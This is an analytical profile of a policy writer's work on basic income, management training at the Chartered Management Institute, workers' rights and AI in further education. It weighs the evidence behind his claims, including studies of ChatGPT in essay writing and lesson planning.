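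The existing trials supported his case for basic income less than he sometimes suggested. His BMJ editorial opened with Dauphin, a small Canadian town where hospital admissions and mental health diagnoses fell during an experiment in the 1970s. He presented it as a test of a regular, unconditional payment to every citizen. But by his own account in the 2015 report, Dauphin's payments went to people who had fallen out of work, and shrank by 50 cents for each dollar they then earned. The health results are therefore good evidence for a guaranteed minimum income, but weaker evidence for paying everyone.

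### The Universal Basic Opportunity Fund

By 2018 Brexit was taking up most of the government's attention, and Painter and his colleagues thought a full basic income unlikely in the near future. They proposed a smaller version, the Universal Basic Opportunity Fund. Every citizen under 55 could draw £5,000 a year for up to two years, whenever they chose within a decade. Dependent children would qualify in the years when a parent claimed, so a family of three could receive £15,000 a year. A lottery would choose the first quarter of adults.

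The payment would not be means-tested. While they drew the money, claimants would give up child benefit, tax credits, unemployment benefits and their tax-free allowances, but would keep housing benefit and most disability and childcare support. They would first discuss their plans for the money with an adviser at an approved college, council, union or advice centre, but the adviser could not refuse them. This approach drew on a study in Morocco, where cash that the government merely labelled as for education seemed to do more for schooling than cash with strict conditions.

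The payments would cost £462bn. Savings on benefits and tax allowances would reduce this to £189bn, or about £14.5bn a year over 13 years. The government would borrow around £200bn and invest it in a fund like Norway's, which had earned 4.1% a year after inflation and fees. With borrowing costs at 0.5%, the authors expected a profit of £7bn a year, about half the annual cost. They listed wealth taxes, levies on company shares and taxes on data as ways to raise more. They acknowledged that the profit was very sensitive to interest rates. There would be no profit if the government's borrowing costs matched the fund's returns.

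A larger weakness of the proposal is that claimants would lose their tax allowances. Painter and colleagues calculated that a high earner would lose £6,558 in allowances over the two years and keep only £3,442 of the £10,000, and they welcomed this as a way to discourage the well-off from claiming. But the same calculation applies to anyone who earns more than £11,500. Polly, one of their fictionalised examples, is a care worker on the minimum wage who supports her partner and wants to finish a qualification and find a better employer. If she stayed in full-time work, her £5,000 a year would be worth about £1,700 to her. Her partner, who has no wages to tax, would keep the full amount.

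The fund would therefore do most for people who stopped earning for a while, for example to study or care for someone. The authors may have wanted this, but £5,000 is not much to live on, even with help towards the rent. They cited as a precedent the Enterprise Allowance Scheme of the 1980s, which paid unemployed people £40 a week to start a business. 18 months after joining, 65% were still in business. But they had needed at least £1,000 in savings or loans to join and had already decided to start a business, so they may have done better than a random quarter of the population would.

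### Cash as an institution

In his book, Painter had preferred institutions to cash, partly because governments found cash easy to take away. He does not seem to have explained directly why he then spent years arguing for a cash payment. The newspaper editorial raised the problem with him in almost his own terms, warning that basic income might be eroded as tax credits had been.

The 2015 report suggests that a payment lasts if everyone gets it. Alaska has paid each resident a yearly share of its oil fund since 1982, and Painter and Thoung reported that about 80% of Alaskans supported it. Child benefit in Britain is a milder example. The coalition announced in 2010 that it would means-test the benefit, but eventually kept the payment universal and taxed high earners who received it. This changes the book's claim by making durability depend on how many people a policy serves rather than on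 whether it is an institution.

Painter also tried to give basic income some features of an institution. In his 2014 post he had defined institutions by their values, membership and association, none of which a bank transfer provides. He and Thoung suggested that recipients aged 18 to 25 should sign a public "contribution contract" with their community, promising to work, learn, care or start a business as far as they could. Five witnesses would support them. Nobody would check whether they kept the promise, but they would have to sign to get the money, which is hard to reconcile with calling it unconditional. The reviewer for Basic Income News saw a danger that a later government would start enforcing the contracts. Painter had a similar objection to Tony Atkinson's rival proposal, a "participation income", because he thought its conditions would let sanctions back in.

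In 2018 Painter and colleagues called basic income "one of the institutions supporting good work", alongside training, childcare and housing. Painter (2021), in *Citizenship and Basic Income*, rejected the charge that it treats people as isolated individuals, and argued that it could strengthen citizenship. This fits the book's concern for agency, but takes a different approach. A care worker with a basic income can leave a bad employer more easily, and Painter expected this to push employers to improve pay and training. At £71 a week, though, her ability to leave would be limited, and she would still lack the say in her next employer's pay that the work association would have given her.

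### Cities of Learning and automation

Painter's work on learning stayed closer to the book. Cities of Learning uses digital badges to connect the courses and activities on offer in a place, so that people can show what they have learned outside formal qualifications. He made the case for it in an essay for further education leaders in *Possibility Thinking* (2017), a collection from the Further Education Trust for Leadership (FETL) that began as a joint project with the RSA. He considered what would happen if colleges led such a movement in Britain, and Ann Limb wrote a response. The trust had asked contributors for "deliberate optimism", so the essay is better read as a proposal than as evidence that badges work. Giving the lead to colleges does avoid one difficulty with his earlier ideas, that nobody knew who would found the new institutions, because colleges already have buildings, teachers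 and links with local employers.

Benedict Dellot and Fabian Wallace-Stephens wrote *The Age of Automation* (2017), the RSA's main work on automation in these years, and Painter led the centre that produced it. The report argued that Britain should adopt artificial intelligence and robotics faster, and warned that some places, occupations and groups would fare much worse than others.

Painter used their findings in the 2018 report, and by then he was less worried about job losses. In 2015 he and Thoung had cited an estimate that up to 47% of jobs were at risk, while noting that the economist David Autor disputed it. In the debate with Buck, he had called mass underemployment "highly probable". Just over two years after the first report, he and his co-authors complained of "undue hyperbole" about job losses and expected no large effect on total employment in the medium term. They still thought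 many people would have to change jobs or retrain, and that basic income would help them do so.

The calmer forecast makes it a little harder to justify paying everyone. If automation mainly hurts particular towns and occupations, retraining the people in them would cost much less than a universal payment. Painter would probably answer that nobody can tell far in advance who those people will be, and that a scheme to pick them out would need the kind of tests and conditions he wanted to abolish.

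## Management, skills and AI: the Chartered Management Institute and Ufi, 2022 to 2026

The RSA expected automation to make many people change jobs or retrain. How well those changes go depends a good deal on managers, who decide who gets training, how a team uses new software and whether to consult staff first. In February 2022 Painter joined the Chartered Management Institute (CMI), the professional body for managers. He ran policy and public affairs, research and the press office, and reported to the chief executive, Ann Francke.

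### The case for better management

While at CMI, Painter argued that Britain manages its organisations badly, which harms its economy and public services. He made an early version of this argument in *The untapped power of UK management could guide us through uncertain times* (2022), an interview that PoliticsHome ran as partner content for CMI. He said the government's strategies on regional inequality and net zero both mentioned management, but no strategy dealt with management itself. He was particularly concerned that small and medium-sized firms, which by his figures employ almost two-thirds of the working population, continually under-invest in their managers because money is tight and training is easy to postpone.

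*Unlocking potential* (Bradbury, 2024) summarises a talk Painter gave to policy fellows at Cambridge in July 2024. He extended his complaint about management to skills in general. Britain, he said, often invested less in skills than other countries, and the countries that did best, such as Ireland and Singapore, often had higher skills levies, which make employers pay towards training. A levy suits the problem of firms putting off training, because a firm that has already paid has a reason to get something back. But it puts that pressure only on firms that have to pay it, and the small firms Painter worried about are the least able to pay it.

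He also cited CMI research that gave Britain a lower management score than the United States, Japan or Germany, and put the cost at over £100 billion in recent decades. Over twenty years, that is £5 billion a year, or roughly 0.2% of national income. If the estimate is right, poor management explains only a small part of Britain's weak productivity.

Painter wrote about public services in *Making the case*, an article for the further education site FE News. Public sector productivity had grown by 4% between 1997 and 2018, against 27% in the wider economy. CMI had partnered with the Social Market Foundation, a cross-party think tank, to collect evidence on what better managers could do about this. The foundation's first briefing reported that health managers with high-level qualifications achieved lower death and infection rates and shorter waits. It also found that a head teacher's management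 ability was essential to a school's success. Painter called the research limited, which seems fair, but later called the evidence on education clear. The article doesn't consider the possibility that well-run hospitals may also attract better-qualified managers.

Stronger evidence that management affects productivity comes from outside CMI. For *Does Management Matter?* (2013), the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues gave randomly chosen Indian textile plants several months of free consulting, and productivity rose by 17% in the first year. This supports Painter's general claim, but it is weaker evidence for the value of management qualifications, because the plants worked with consultants on the factory floor and did not send their managers on a course.

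The difference matters because CMI sells such qualifications. It is the only body that can award Chartered Manager status, and in its reports it recommends its own courses as part of the remedy for the problems it describes. It says organisations that invest in management training improve their performance by an average of 23%, and that each Chartered Manager adds £310,000 to an employer's revenue over five years. CMI carried out or took part in the research behind both figures.

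### Accidental managers

The best-known research from Painter's time at CMI is a survey with the polling company YouGov, published as CMI's *Taking Responsibility* (2023). In June 2023 YouGov questioned 2,524 employees with management experience and 2,018 without, all online. The survey found that 82% of people who became managers had no formal management training when they started. CMI calls them "accidental managers", people who got the job because they were popular, good at their previous work or available.

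Only 33% of current managers had never had any formal training, so about half of all managers seem to have been trained after starting the job. Fortune (2023) nevertheless reported that 82% of bosses were accidental managers. That figure includes people who took a management course in their second month, though few people would call them untrained today. The mistake is easy to make from CMI's own report, because a heading leaves out the words about new managers.

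The term's meaning has also changed. HRreview reported an earlier CMI figure of 68% for managers who had not wanted to manage anyone when they began their careers. In 2024 the recruitment agency Robert Walters used "accidental" for managers with no formal training for their roles and put the figure at 66%, twice CMI's figure for current managers, according to Fortune (2024). The agency surveyed only white-collar professionals and may have asked a different question, but the gap is wide enough that the size of the problem is uncertain.

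At Cambridge, Painter cited another finding from the survey, that 28% of workers had left a job because of a bad relationship with a manager. That figure covers their whole working lives, and the survey doesn't show that the managers were untrained. Half of workers with an ineffective manager planned to leave within a year, compared with 21% of those with an effective one. Some of that difference is probably due to people who dislike their jobs rating their managers lower.

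The comparison of trained and untrained managers is the evidence most relevant to CMI's case. Trained managers were more likely to be confident in their abilities (83% against 71%) and to use new technology to improve efficiency (66% against 50%). But the managers were describing themselves, and people who are taught on a course to ask for feedback also learn that they are expected to say they do. Employers that pay for training may also already be better run or better funded. Reports from the managers' staff would have been more convincing. YouGov surveyed workers too, but the report does not match them to their managers.

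### Workers' rights

In spring 2024, Painter defended the Labour Party's New Deal for Working People in a City AM article, *Employers are reforming workers' rights and Labour is right to follow their lead*. The plans of Labour, then in opposition, included basic rights from the first day in a job and a right to switch off after hours. Painter thought the plans mostly formalised what good employers already did. He mentioned the repair chain Timpson, which lets staff do whatever they think right to serve a customer, and the retailer Wickes, which had offered some staff a four-day week.

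CMI had polled more than 1,000 managers, of whom 83% believed that improving workers' rights can help productivity. Over 70% thought the specific proposals were important. Keir Starmer, the Labour leader, quoted the 83% figure to the shopworkers' union the same week. The poll measured managers' opinions rather than productivity, and it is easy to agree that better rights "can" help. It is better evidence for Painter's other point, that managers were less hostile to the plans than the business lobby was.

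Good employers may already behave this way, but Painter argued that a law would encourage others to reflect on how they treat their staff. He could have made a stronger case by drawing on his own book, since a legal right, like the pay rates of his proposed work associations, is meant to stop bad employers from undercutting good ones. The associations would also have given employees a part in setting their pay, whereas the article calls for security, flexibility and considerate managers. It contrasts modern employers with those "stuck in the old battles between workers and bosses". A care worker might be much better off with a modern employer but still have no formal say in her wages.

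Labour won the election that July and passed the Employment Rights Act in 2025. By April 2026 Petra Wilton held Painter's old post. CMI's *Highlights* (2026) quotes her complaining that managers were not getting the tools to understand the new rules.

### The move to Ufi

Ufi (2025) announced Painter's appointment on 27 February 2025. He leads its work on grants, public affairs and partnerships. Ufi had helped fund Cities of Learning while he was at the RSA, and has since led a commission on digital badges, so the job took him back to an earlier interest. By March 2026 Ufi had supported more than 350 projects and organisations, according to its *VocTech Directory 11th Edition* (2026), and was launching a £2.85 million programme to spread vocational technology that already works.

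The higher education site Wonkhe still listed Painter at CMI in August 2026, but the education technology show Bett listed him at Ufi that year. Ufi's profile of him links to a Substack newsletter.

### Oversight of AI

Painter set out his general view of AI in June 2025, in *Shaping AI with purpose*, after speaking at a seminar on the future of assessment and qualifications. He recalled that the RSA's research on automation had found that Britain invested too little in technology. He thought new technology usually spreads far more slowly than the hype suggests. But generative AI, which produces text and images on request, seemed different to him because it had faults that earlier technology lacked, such as hallucinations (false statements presented as fact). He feared that some organisations would adopt it in harmful ways while others would miss its benefits out of caution.

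He agreed with the other speakers on keeping a "human in the loop", but wanted this to mean "maintaining human oversight over systems, not just within them". If a college uses AI to write feedback on students' work, for example, oversight within the system means that a tutor checks each comment before the student sees it. If the tutor has a hundred comments to approve in an afternoon, the check can easily become a formality. Oversight over the system would let tutors and students help decide whether the college uses AI for feedback at all, and when it should stop.

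This is the book's idea of agency applied to software. Painter wrote that these technologies could be hugely beneficial "as long as we have agency". He didn't say in the post who would do the overseeing, though a governing body, a union and a regulator would probably make quite different decisions about the same system.

He was more specific in August 2025, in *AI is game-changing when it's human, ethical and equitable*, an article for the further education newspaper FE Week. Painter accepted that technology companies were driven by profit, that their systems reproduced racial and gender biases, and that their environmental impact was high. He still thought colleges would be wrong to avoid AI, because students and tutors would use consumer AI whether or not their college approved. "You are an AI organisation already", he told college leaders. He warned that if they ignored this, students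 would use AI to skip the thinking they were supposed to learn, and those who were good with it would gain an unfair advantage.

The claim about use is well founded. Poet and Aston's *Teachers' use of ChatGPT in lesson preparation can save time* reports that by August 2024, 57% of schoolteachers in one poll were using an AI tool for their work. A college therefore needs a policy on AI, but it could respond with supervised assessments and more work done in class instead of buying or building AI systems. Painter's case for adoption therefore depends on evidence that well-designed use helps. He gave examples of colleges that had tried it, including Activate Learning, whose early evaluations showed better results and well-being, and Basingstoke College of Technology, which hosted an event for Ufi the following year. Ufi exists to promote learning technology, so it has some interest in the answer,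 as CMI had with management training. The argument relies mainly on two studies.

### The essay-writing study

Painter wrote that a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) showed a "cognitive deficit" when students outsource their learning to AI, and that "brain first, AI later" was a good combination for reviewing work. For the study, *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues divided 54 participants into three groups. One group wrote short essays with ChatGPT, one with a search engine and one with no tools. The participants had 20 minutes for each essay and wore caps that recorded their brains' electrical activity.

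Over three sessions, the ChatGPT group showed the weakest connectivity between brain regions, felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble quoting from them. Eighteen participants returned for a fourth session and swapped conditions. Those who switched from ChatGPT to writing alone still showed weaker connectivity than people who had worked without tools from the start, while brain activity increased in those who switched from writing alone to ChatGPT.

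The first half of Painter's reading goes further than the study. Kosmyna told Scientific American that more connectivity isn't necessarily good or bad, since it can also mean inefficient thinking or overload. The main behavioural result was that people who had not written all of an essay themselves were worse at quoting it, which is unsurprising and doesn't test what they learned. In a comment on the study, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) calculated that such a design needs about 159 participants. They also pointed out that the search engine group could quote as well as the group with no tools, so relying on outside help was not harmful in general.

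"Brain first, AI later" has even less support. It comes from the fourth session, in which everyone returned to a topic they had already written about. Familiarity with the topic could explain the changes, and no group repeated a topic with its original tool for comparison. Participants also used ChatGPT to write a new essay, not to review their earlier one, so the study didn't test the use Painter recommends. The memory result is also in doubt. The paper's summary reports better recall among people who switched to ChatGPT, but Stanković and colleagues found that its results section shows the other group quoted more accurately.

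Later research provides better evidence for Painter's warning. *PAUSE* (2026) describes an analysis of 3.2 million interactions with tutoring software over ten years. After ChatGPT appeared, students spent much less time on the kinds of problem AI could do for them, and did worse on those kinds of question in later supervised tests. *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026) found that more senior students and those with more experience of AI did not automatically use it more responsibly. That supports his view that colleges should not leave students to work out responsible use on their own, though neither study shows which designs would help.

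### The lesson-planning trial

The second study is much stronger. *ChatGPT in lesson preparation* (Roy, Poet and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with 259 science teachers in 68 English secondary schools. For ten weeks, teachers in some schools used ChatGPT and a guide to it to plan lessons for pupils aged 11 to 13, while the others avoided generative AI. In the second half of the trial, the ChatGPT group spent 56.2 minutes a week on this planning, compared with 81.5 minutes in the other group, a saving of 31%. The Education Endowment Foundation, which co-funded the trial, gave the result a high security rating.

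Painter correctly reported the saving as 30%, but his claim of "no impact on lesson quality" is a little too strong. A panel of teachers saw no noticeable difference when they compared a sample of worksheets and other resources without knowing how each was made, but nobody measured what the pupils learned. The sample was also limited, and the evaluators said the finding "should be treated with caution", according to Schools Week.

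The saving was also 25 minutes a week on one part of a teacher's timetable. Most teachers used ChatGPT for only one or two activities in a lesson, typically to write quiz questions or find ideas. That is encouraging in one way, because they saved time without handing over the whole job. College tutors in plumbing or social care might save more time or less, since much of their teaching is practical.

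One result is relevant to Painter's worry about deskilling. According to NFER, the research body that ran the trial, teachers who were less confident in their science knowledge were among those more likely to save time. AI may help these teachers most, but they are also the least likely to notice when it gets the science wrong. A check by the tutor would not catch those errors, which is a good reason to oversee the whole system as well.

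### AI and jobs

Painter wrote little about AI's effect on employment in either of his 2025 articles, though it had been central to his work at the RSA. He returned to the subject when he chaired a session on AI and work at Ufi's *Week of VocTech 2026*. The panel included David Willetts, president of the Resolution Foundation, and Liz Williams, chief executive of the digital skills group FutureDotNow. They discussed where AI could improve productivity and job quality, and where it might deepen inequality or weaken entry-level routes into work.

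The last of these is awkward for anyone who relies on retraining, as Painter and his co-authors did in 2018. People who retrain still need an employer willing to take on a beginner, and if AI does the work beginners used to do, a new qualification or digital badge may not be enough to get them started.
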